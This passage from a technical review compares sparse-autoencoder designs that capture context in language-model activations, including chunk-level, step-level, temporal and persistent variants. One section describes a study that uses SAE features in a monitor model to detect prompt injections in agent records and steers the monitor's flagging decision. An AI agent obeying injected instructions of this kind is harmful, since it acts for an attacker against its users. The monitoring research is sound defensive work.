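Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond Token Scale*, applied averaging to ordinary documents and varied what the SAE has to predict across three designs. They took pairs of adjacent chunks, $A$ and $B$, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and ran the model on each chunk separately. The position count restarted at each chunk, and no token in $B$ could attend to $A$. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the chunks' average activations and $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ is the SAE's output for $\mu_A$, the three designs minimise the following losses, plus a term that revives unused features.

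**Mean-Chunk** rebuilds the average it was given, as a turn-averaged SAE does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2 .$$

**Cross-Chunk** predicts the neighbouring chunk's average, in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\Big).$$

**Joint-Chunk** does both, with the first half of its features making the prediction for the neighbour:

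$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left(\frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right).$$

Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the overall average, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. In the main comparison, $\alpha$ is 0.25, so rebuilding the chunk counts for 80% of the loss and predicting its neighbour for 20%.

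Cross-Chunk should learn whatever two passages from one document have in common. Neighbouring chunks share a lot, since an ordinary neural network without a sparsity limit could explain 68% of the variance in one chunk's average from its neighbour's average. Names and phrases that occur in only one chunk help little with this prediction, so Cross-Chunk should be even less likely than Mean-Chunk to represent them.

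Wang and colleagues trained all three designs and two token-level baselines on the same billion tokens, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each SAE had 65,536 features and kept 128 active on average. The baselines were a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE, which encourages some features to behave similarly on adjacent tokens.

To count high-level features, they sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, compared with 17.2% for the standard SAE and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE.

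This probably overstates the difference. The language model couldn't see activation values, so it apparently couldn't tell which token had activated a token-level feature. A feature for a concept expressed at one word in an otherwise unrelated passage could easily fail. The Okafor feature would be hard to recognise under these conditions even if the text included the introduction.

### Finding related passages and reasoning without cue words

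In a retrieval test, Wang and colleagues used one chunk of a document to find another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates. The correct chunk shared few words with the query, and all candidates had the same length. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE and 0.7% for random guessing. The features represent something beyond shared vocabulary, though the test is similar to Cross-Chunk's training task.

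Wang and colleagues also report that Cross-Chunk's features have the strongest "persistence", the tendency of a feature to fire in both of two adjacent chunks more often than in two chunks from different documents. Because the model reads each chunk alone, this shows that both passages contain evidence for the feature, but not that the model carried a signal from one to the other. The result therefore can't be compared with Luo and colleagues' measurements.

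The reasoning test is closer to the cue-word experiments by Ma and colleagues. It covers five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (dropping an earlier choice after running into a problem). For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words. Wang and colleagues used 400 to choose one feature per SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents. Then they had the test passages rewritten in two ways, one that kept the reasoning but removed the cue words, and one that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning.

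With the cue words removed, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages. Both token-level baselines detected under 5%.

The gap is large, but the test was harder on the baselines. The rewriting removed general cues like "wait" and also the specific words on which the token-level SAEs' chosen features had fired. It didn't target whatever the Mean-Chunk feature relied on. Wang and colleagues defend this design by arguing that people searching for reasoning will often meet passages without such words. That is reasonable, and it makes Mean-Chunk's 66% a useful result. But each baseline's low score comes from one chosen feature, and another feature might have done better on the rewritten passages. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the best detection rate across all five kinds of reasoning.

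How token scores were combined also affected the results. A token-level feature normally counted as detecting a passage if any token exceeded the threshold. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the standard SAE's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting passages that contained only the cue words rose by 24 points. Some of a chunk-level SAE's resistance to cue words may therefore come from averaging alone, and researchers can average an existing SAE's features without training a new one.

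### Encoding steps of reasoning

Chatbots often solve problems in written steps, which offer another natural unit. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, give each step one code but don't average anything. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier steps $C$ followed by the current step $s$. A sparse layer turns its final activation into a code $z$. A second language model then reads $C$ and $z$ and writes out the step. If the step has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, training minimises

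$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C, z, t_{<i}) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards reconstructing the step accurately, and the second limits how much the code can contain. Since the decoder already has the earlier steps, the code only has to supply what is new. For example, if a step copies a number from an earlier one, the code can record which number to copy instead of its value.

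Yang and colleagues tested the codes by training small networks to predict properties of a step from them. For each property, the table compares their better version with the better of two token-level baselines. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 is a set of harder problems.

| Property | Naive guess | Token-level SAE | Step-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
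| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Follows logically from earlier steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| Error in predicted length, GSM8K | 28.0 tokens | 25.8 tokens | 2.0 tokens |

The gain in judging logical connection is the most relevant here, because that property depends on earlier text. The result for length is less impressive, because a code that lets the decoder copy the step has to include the step's length. Since the encoder has already read the step, the results also don't support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a model has some information about whether a step is correct before writing it.

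The codes also differ from ordinary SAE features. The two language models start as copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B and are trained to encode and reconstruct steps, so the features describe these trained copies and may not describe the original model. The sparse layer is no wider than the activation it receives, and between 16% and 29% of its units are active on a typical step, far more than in most SAEs.

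In another test, Yang and colleagues encoded a step in one problem and decoded it in the context of another. Language models rated how independent the new text was of the original problem, and the average scores were at least 4.9 out of 5. The code therefore leaves out most of the earlier context, as intended. This makes the features harder to explain from isolated examples, because an explainer that can't see the earlier totals, for instance, can learn little from a code for "use the second of the two totals".

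Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, took a simpler approach. They ran a reasoning model on each question and its full response, and kept only the activation at the delimiter that ends each step. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on these activations, using responses to 500 mathematics problems. Because the model reads everything up to the delimiter, the activation can contain information from any earlier step, and no averaging dilutes it. The method depends on the model storing a summary at the delimiter, as Gurnee and Tegmark found at full stops.

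Zhang and colleagues found features that were active when the model re-examined earlier work or switched to a new approach. They combined several of the re-examination features into one direction and removed it from the activations while the model worked. The model then checked itself less and, in their worked example, reached the same answer in fewer words. Strengthening the direction had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but it doesn't show what earlier text activates it. Reflective steps often begin with words like "wait", so inserting such cue words into other text would be a sensible next test.

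*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) also uses an SAE trained on averaged activations, in this case from GPT-2 Medium on reasoning prompts. The SAE has only 256 features.

### What happens to a distant cause

The designs differ most in how much earlier text can affect a code.

| Design | What one code covers | What the model reads before it | A cause outside that span |
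|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged and nested | One turn | Earlier turns, in the attribution graphs | Can affect the code, if enough tokens respond to it |
| Chunk-level | 32 to 512 tokens | Nothing | Cannot affect the code |
| Step-level, Yang and colleagues | One step | All earlier steps | The code mostly leaves it out |
| Step-level, Zhang and colleagues | One delimiter token | The question and all earlier steps | Can affect the code, if the model stores it there |

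The example story introduces Dr Okafor at token 120 and repeats her surname at token 620. A 512-token chunk that includes the later surname can start at any of 512 places, and only 12 of them, about 2%, also include the start of the introduction. Otherwise, the model reads the surname without the full introduction. Cross-Chunk's prediction of the neighbouring chunk doesn't help, because the model read that chunk in isolation too. Even if both mentions fall in one chunk, the signal of 8 at the surname adds only 0.016 to the average over the chunk's 512 tokens.

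Shorter chunks would dilute the signal less, since a signal of 8 adds 0.25 to the average of 32 tokens. However, a 32-token chunk can't include both mentions. Averaging the whole story as one span would include both, but would reduce the signal to 0.008 if the story is 1,000 tokens long.

A turn-averaged SAE is better suited to the chat in which the user asks at the start for every answer to rhyme. The request could affect hundreds of tokens in each reply, so its effect might survive averaging. The explainer may still get the label wrong, because Der and colleagues' prompt includes the text back to the start of the reply, rather than just a few tokens, but omits the earlier turns. The explainer would probably write "rhyming verse" whether or not the feature depends on the request.

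Including the earlier turns is practical. At 168 tokens per turn, 25 examples take 4,200 tokens per feature, and adding one earlier turn of the same length to each example would double that to 8,400. Including the whole 30,000-token documents would take 750,000 tokens per feature, which is practical only for a few features.

Replacing text can also show what a turn feature depends on, provided the averaged tokens stay the same. A researcher would keep the rhyming reply word for word, replace the request with an ordinary question, and average over the reply alone. If the feature falls from 3.0 to 0.4, it depends on the request, but if it stays near 3.0, it describes the verse. Shortening the reply would be a poor test because it changes both what the model has read and which tokens are averaged.

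This test doesn't work with a chunk-level SAE used as Wang and colleagues trained it, because the model never reads the request and the reply together. Someone could run the model on the whole conversation and give the SAE the reply's average activation, but the SAE wasn't trained on activations of that kind. A researcher who wants passage-level features that can depend on earlier text should train the SAE on passage averages from runs on the full document.

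## Autoencoders that track features across tokens

Averaging over a turn or passage loses the position of each signal in it. Three other designs keep a code for each token but let neighbouring or earlier tokens influence it. All three address the complaint that token-level SAEs treat each activation as unrelated to the one before.

### The independence argument

Activations at neighbouring tokens are related. If token 300 is in the middle of a long English passage, token 301 is almost certainly in English too. A token-level SAE can't use this relationship, so it has to represent "English prose" from scratch at every token and incurs the sparsity penalty each time.

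The sparsity penalty may explain why features about a whole passage often fire at scattered tokens within it. Suppose a topic contributes an amount $a$ along a feature's direction, and ignore the other features. The best activation $f$ minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = \max(0,\, a - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 2$, the feature is on only where $a$ exceeds 1. If the topic's contribution varies between 0.8 and 1.2 over a paragraph, the feature will turn on and off even though the topic never changes. An explainer that sees the marked tokens may then look for a useful reason why those tokens were active and others weren't, when there is none.

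One remedy would be an autoencoder that records only changes in which features are active. A feature for Cantonese would fire once, where the text switches to Cantonese, and would count as active until the text switched back. The autoencoder would have to use earlier tokens to do this, and if it processed them in a complicated way, people would have to interpret that processing too.

*Priors in Time* expresses the criticism in Bayesian terms. Training an SAE amounts to finding the most probable codes $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for a text's activations, given a prior belief about which codes are likely.

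1. The most probable codes minimise $-\log P(x \mid z) - \log P(z)$.
2. In the SAE's loss, the squared error plays the part of the first term, and the sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)$ plays the part of the second.
3. The prior is therefore

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)} .$$

Using the same factor for every token in the product means that the codes are independent and identically distributed. The SAE therefore assumes that, on average, as many features are active at the start of a document as at the end. SAEs that keep a fixed number of activations make the same assumption.

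The researchers used two measurements to show that real activations are different. They projected the activation at one token onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would already explain about 22% of evenly spread variance, and real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 2,304 directions.

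For the other measurement, they compared activations at the same position in different texts. The inverse of the average squared cosine similarity gives an effective number of directions in use, which rose steadily with position. They conclude that explaining later tokens takes more concepts. But the statistic measures variety across documents, not how many concepts each token needs. It would rise even if every activation contained exactly one concept, as long as the range of concepts widened later in the texts.

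Even with the independence prior, a trained SAE can produce similar codes from token to token if the text's activations are similar. The prior only means that training doesn't reward this consistency, which the new designs are meant to change.

### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* makes the smallest change of the three. A Temporal SAE sets aside 20% of its features as "high-level" before training. These features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and all the features together must reconstruct it fully. An extra term then pushes the high-level features towards similar values on adjacent tokens:

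$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} + \text{a mirror-image term.}$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code at token $t$ of the $i$th text in a batch of $N$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The term is low when a token's code is more similar to the code of the token just before it than to codes from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the term could be made low by giving every token the same high-level code. The mirror-image term compares the earlier token's code with the later token's code and with codes from other texts.

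The researchers trained Temporal SAEs with 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The new term barely reduced accuracy. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a standard SAE. They measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma, the high-level group scored 0.10, the low-level group 0.15 and the standard SAE 0.13.

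They also trained simple classifiers on the codes for the last 20 tokens of exam questions. Classifiers using the Temporal SAE's codes were better than those using other SAEs' codes at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Strengthening individual high-level features from the Temporal SAE changed the subject of Gemma's text while keeping it coherent. Strengthening features from the comparison SAEs often made the model repeat one token.

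Features that stay active through a passage are convenient for comparing whole texts, but their labels can still mislead. The researchers compared the responses people had chosen and rejected in a safety dataset, and found that features labelled "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were more active in the rejected ones. This was probably because rejected responses were longer, with an average of 49 tokens compared with 38 for chosen ones, and longer answers contained more quotations and formal prose.

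In the demonstration most relevant to distant evidence, the researchers joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm*. Most of the top features switched on and off at the boundaries, but some kept firing in later texts unrelated to them. The researchers suggest that the model was retaining earlier context. If so, these features are good candidates for long-range features. Removing the earlier text and rerunning the model would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

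The training term compares each token only with the one before it. In a variation, the researchers compared each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens earlier. With five features per classifier, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 0.11, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. The longer range helps the SAE represent the current passage, but it still doesn't train the SAE to connect a surname with an introduction 500 tokens earlier. The Okafor feature fires on a surname and not on the word before it, so the training term would tend to keep it out of the high-level group.

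### Temporal Feature Analysis

*Priors in Time* proposes a larger change, Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) .$$

The columns of $D$ are feature directions, as in an ordinary decoder. The two codes come from different procedures.

- For the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, an attention layer inside the autoencoder compares the current activation with the earlier ones and combines information from those that match.
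- The new code $z_{n,t}$ comes from an ordinary sparse encoder applied to the remainder, $x_t - D z_{p,t}$.

Training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty on the new code alone. The independence assumption therefore now applies only to what is new at each token, rather than to the whole code. The researchers acknowledge that even the new parts may not be independent.

The attention layer uses the current activation to determine where to attend, so "predictable" here doesn't mean predicted before the token is seen. At "Okafor", the layer could use the surname to find the introduction. Its attention weights might then point an explainer to the right sentence, but they would show where the autoencoder attended, and the language model may have used a different source.

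On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis and a standard SAE both explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, while the new part explained 66%. A component that hardly changes can be large and still explain little variance, so the 80% doesn't measure how much of the model's information comes from context.

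The researchers then tested the codes on several kinds of text.

- **Stories.** GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with clear changes of event. Predictable codes were similar within an event and different across events. Standard SAE codes were dissimilar almost everywhere.
- **Misleading sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable code related the phrases in much the same way in such sentences and in unambiguous versions. The standard codes changed a great deal.
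- **Conversations.** The predictable code separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly along the conversation.
- **Invented maps.** The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-word random walk across it. A plot of the predictable codes recovered the grid, while standard codes recovered it only partly.

The invented map is the strongest evidence that these codes depend on context, because the model can't know the grid from training. The researchers replaced the code at the last word with the code for another square. For four of the nine squares, this changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid would require. However, each word comes up about 55 times in 500 steps, so the recent text contains plenty of evidence for the layout. The stories were mostly shorter than 150 tokens and the misleading sentences were 20 to 40 tokens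 long, so those tests cover short distances.

The predictable code is hard to label because it is dense. In one Gemma version, about 2,000 directions took part in it, though they varied together in only 20 to 30 independent ways. The researchers ran a standard explanation pipeline on the new code and showed readable features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. They don't offer labels for individual units of the predictable code, so existing pipelines are least able to describe the part designed to hold context.

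Training can also fail. The two codes are meant to reconstruct the activation together, but in early runs on Llama 3.1 8B the new code often did so almost alone, leaving the predictable code useless. Changing how the new code selects its active features fixed this in the middle of the model, but the problem remained in a layer about 80% of the way through. The researchers suspect that late layers discard context that isn't needed for the next prediction, in which case a standard SAE may suit those layers better.

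### Measuring persistence before building it in

Luo and colleagues first asked whether standard SAE features already persist. They computed $R_j(\tau)$, the share of the rise along a feature's direction that remains $\tau$ tokens after the feature fires. They measured it at lags from 1 to 512 tokens in documents of up to 1,024 tokens, and included only features that fired at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable examples at every lag.

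The control text mixed sentences so that no two consecutive ones came from the same document. Persistence fell with the lag $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in real documents and as $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the control. On those curves, 26% of the persistence at lag 1 remains at a lag of 64 tokens in real documents, compared with about 2% in the control.

A document's continuity could produce this difference in two ways. The model might carry a signal forward, or a document about dogs might keep mentioning dogs. Shuffling the sentences removes both effects. Separating them would require keeping the later sentences and replacing the earlier ones.

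Luo and colleagues also tested whether a feature's past activation helps to reconstruct the current token. They took a trained SAE and added back a fraction of each feature's earlier activation, fitting the fraction separately for each feature. On Pythia-160M, this removed 0.89% of a standard SAE's remaining error at a lag of one token and 0.22% at 32 tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the reduction fell from about 0.40% at one token to 0.02% at 16 tokens. Activations from the control text gave no improvement. The effect is real but small, which may limit what an SAE designed around it can learn.

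### Persistent SAEs

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state. The encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for feature $j$ at token $t$, as usual. The state then combines this with its own previous value:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} .$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from $h$ instead of $a$. The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ (unrelated to the sparsity penalty) is learned with the other parameters, up to a maximum of 0.999. Training raises a feature's coefficient if carrying the feature forward improves the reconstruction of later tokens.

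After a feature stops firing, its state is multiplied by $\lambda_j$ at each token, so it halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda_j$ tokens. The same equation gives how slowly the state builds up when the feature fires constantly.

| Coefficient | Tokens for the state to halve | Tokens of constant firing to reach 90% | Share left after 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 22 | Effectively none |
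| 0.99 | 69 | 230 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,302 | 61% |

When the state fades slowly, each activation also adds little to it. With a coefficient of 0.99, one activation of 8 raises the state by only 0.08, and raising the state to 8 in one step would take an activation of 800. The update therefore can't easily implement the code that records only changes, in which a feature fires once and stays fully on.

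The learned coefficients are mostly low. Even the 95th percentile for Pythia-160M, about 0.44, corresponds to a half-life of less than one token. Luo and colleagues define slow features as the 1% with the highest coefficients and fast features as the lowest 50%. Of the five slow features they list for each model, the slowest in Pythia has a coefficient of 0.70 and a half-life of two tokens, and the slowest in Gemma, a feature for cosmology, has a coefficient of 0.92 and a half-life of eight. Some unlisted features may be slower, but the listed ones have half-lives of only a few words.

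Features seem to need different coefficients. When Luo and colleagues made all the features in the Pythia SAE share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which leaves almost no memory. The median coefficient also rose with model size, from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The researchers suggest that larger models may devote more features to tracking context, but leave testing this to later work.

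### Slow features are harder to explain

Luo and colleagues scored explanations using contexts of 1,024 tokens instead of the usual 32. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from the contexts with the highest activations, then used that description to predict where the feature's activation would exceed a threshold in other contexts.

| Features | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
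| Persistent SAE, slow | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fast | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Standard SAE, all | 0.91 | 0.87 |

So slow features remain harder to explain even when the explainer has much more text. Longer contexts may still help, because nobody scored the same features with 32 tokens for comparison. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, and a stronger one might find patterns it missed.

The scores describe the sparse activations $a$, not the states $h$ that give slow features their name. On the smoothness measure, the states of Gemma's slow features scored 0.03 and their activations scored 0.26, making the activations jumpier than a standard SAE's features. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that much of the states' smoothness comes directly from the update equation, which multiplies every new activation by $1 - \lambda_j$.

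Slow features also fire unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast ones fire more on nouns. An explainer therefore sees commas and the word "and" marked, and has to work out that the feature concerns a topic such as cosmology. The firing on punctuation fits the earlier finding that models store summaries at full stops. A pipeline might do better if it gave each passage one value for the feature's state, as the pipeline for turn-averaged features does, but Luo and colleagues didn't try that.

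### Tracking the subject of a text

The states of slow features indicate a text's subject well. Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the subject at each token. The table gives the classifier's results for Gemma 2 2B as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Features given to the classifier | Variance explained by the SAE | 1% of features | 10% | All |
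|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 73% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Standard SAE, random order | 73% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, running average with coefficient 0.9, random order | 25% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The slowest 1% of features (164) did almost as well as the whole autoencoder and nearly as well as features chosen using the subject labels. Anyone looking for topic features in a Persistent SAE can therefore start from the coefficients without labelling anything.

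For the last row of the table, Luo and colleagues applied the same running average to every feature of an ordinary SAE, leaving its encoder unchanged. With all the features available, this gave the best score of any row. The averaging ruins the reconstruction, so it can't replace a Persistent SAE in work that needs accurate activations. But the result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because someone who only wants to follow the subject of a text can average the features of an SAE they already have.

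Averaging helps because evidence about a subject is scattered over many tokens. In one example with four subjects, the average similarity of the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects. For the activations from which those states were computed, the difference was only 0.03. So the states mainly add up weak clues from the last few words, and this result can be explained without evidence from hundreds of tokens back.

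### Remembering a prompt injection

The study's best test of long distances uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Luo and colleagues used records of agents running on Llama 3.3 70B in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They kept only failed attacks, because an agent carrying out the attack would reveal the answer.

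The researchers used Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor to process each record. They trained a classifier on its activations at the last token of the untrusted text, to tell injections from harmless text, then applied it without retraining up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the best results at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew, while the slow features' states kept a clearer signal.

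They also tested whether the signal affects the monitor's answer. At several distances, they asked Gemma whether the record should be flagged and changed Gemma's activation by adding a direction built from the classifier's most useful features. Directions from slow features shifted the answer towards "yes" most strongly and consistently, while those from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

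The decaying state is unlikely to explain these results. A feature with a coefficient of 0.92 keeps less than a trillionth of its original state after 350 tokens. To keep even 10%, it would need a coefficient above 0.993. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same slow features also fire again later because Gemma's own activations still carry the earlier context. This explanation seems more plausible, and if it's right, these features depend on distant text in the sense relevant to this report.

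The feature could also be responding to new evidence of the attack in later text, rather than retaining information about the injection. An agent that has read a malicious instruction may comment on it, refuse it or begin to follow it before stopping, and any of these would leave such evidence. Replacing only the injection with harmless text would show which explanation is right, but the study doesn't include this test.

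The comparison has other limits as well:

- A classifier trained at one position can fail later because the signal has changed form. The fall in accuracy for other representations doesn't prove that they lost the information.
- The intervention used 128 features from each group. That is most of the 164 slow features but under 2% of the 8,192 fast ones, so the two directions came from very different selections.
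- The monitor was a separate model. As Luo and colleagues say, changing its answer doesn't show that slow features affect what the original agent does.

### How the designs compare

Luo and colleagues trained all these designs on about 500 million tokens each, with 16,384 features.

| Design | Main assumption | Parameters, Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B |
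|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Each token is separate | 75.5 million | 94% | 73% |
| Temporal SAE | A chosen 20% of features should match on adjacent tokens | 75.5 million | 93% | 70% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Activations split into a predictable and a new part | 1,112 million | 91% | 62% |
| Persistent SAE | Each feature fades at its own constant rate | 75.5 million plus 16,384 | 93% | 73% |

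Luo and colleagues object that the other two designs fix in advance which part of the code should carry context. In a Persistent SAE, this is learned in training for each feature. But the design still requires every state to fade exponentially, so a state can't hold steady and then drop when the subject changes.

Luo and colleagues also criticise Temporal Feature Analysis for its size and accuracy. Its attention layer adds about a billion parameters, making it 15 to 43 times as large as a standard SAE, which is a definite disadvantage. In their runs it also explained 11 percentage points less of Gemma's variance, a gap that *Priors in Time* does not report. This gap may depend on the training set-up, because Luo and colleagues used half as many tokens as the original researchers and a learning rate chosen for the other SAEs. The original researchers also say that they had hardly tuned their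 method and expect better versions.

Luo and colleagues' results for the Temporal SAE on Pythia need similar caution. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, the high-level features were smoother (0.09) than the low-level ones (0.17). In the version that Luo and colleagues trained, the order was reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the low-level ones. The designers intended the high-level features to be smoother, so this version may not be a fair example of a Temporal SAE. On Gemma, the order was as expected.

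The deeper disagreement is about what a feature is. *Priors in Time* argues that context is better described by smooth paths through many directions than by separate features. Luo and colleagues keep one direction per feature so that people can inspect, label and alter each one. Their design is easier to use with existing explanation pipelines, which are built for lists of separate features. But if the paths are the better description, labeling each direction separately will miss part of what the model represents.

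### Is a slow feature a long-range feature?

There is usually no reason to expect a feature that depends on distant evidence to persist across tokens. The Okafor feature need not stay active after the surname, so a Persistent SAE would probably give it a low coefficient and group it with the fast features. Temporal Feature Analysis could put it in either code, depending on whether the attention layer learned to connect introductions with later surnames.

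Ranking features by their learned coefficients would therefore miss it, as would ranking them by measured persistence. Some slow features may still be long-range, such as those in the injection study, which seem to fire again long after their cause.

The training sequences were also only 256 tokens long. Luo and colleagues reset every state to zero at the start of each sequence, so training never rewarded a feature for carrying its state more than 255 tokens. A coefficient of 0.999 would keep 77% of a state over that distance. Training therefore provided little signal to separate a feature that should last 700 tokens from one that should last 7,000.

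With these designs, shortening the text to test how much context a feature needs can overstate the requirement, because the autoencoder's own state takes time to build up. If a feature with a coefficient of 0.92 fires constantly, its state takes about 28 tokens to reach 90% of its full value, even if the language model uses no context. With a coefficient of 0.99, it takes about 230 tokens. The test should therefore use the activation $a$, which depends on earlier text only through the language model.

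The state does have one advantage for writing explanations, since its history is a simple sum:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \sum_{s \le t} (1 - \lambda_j)\, \lambda_j^{\,t-s}\, a_j^{(s)} .$$

Each term is the exact contribution of one earlier token's activation. A pipeline could use these terms to choose an excerpt long enough to cover, say, 90% of the state and to mark the tokens that contributed most. It would still have to run the shortening test on those tokens, since the activation at any of them may depend on text further back.
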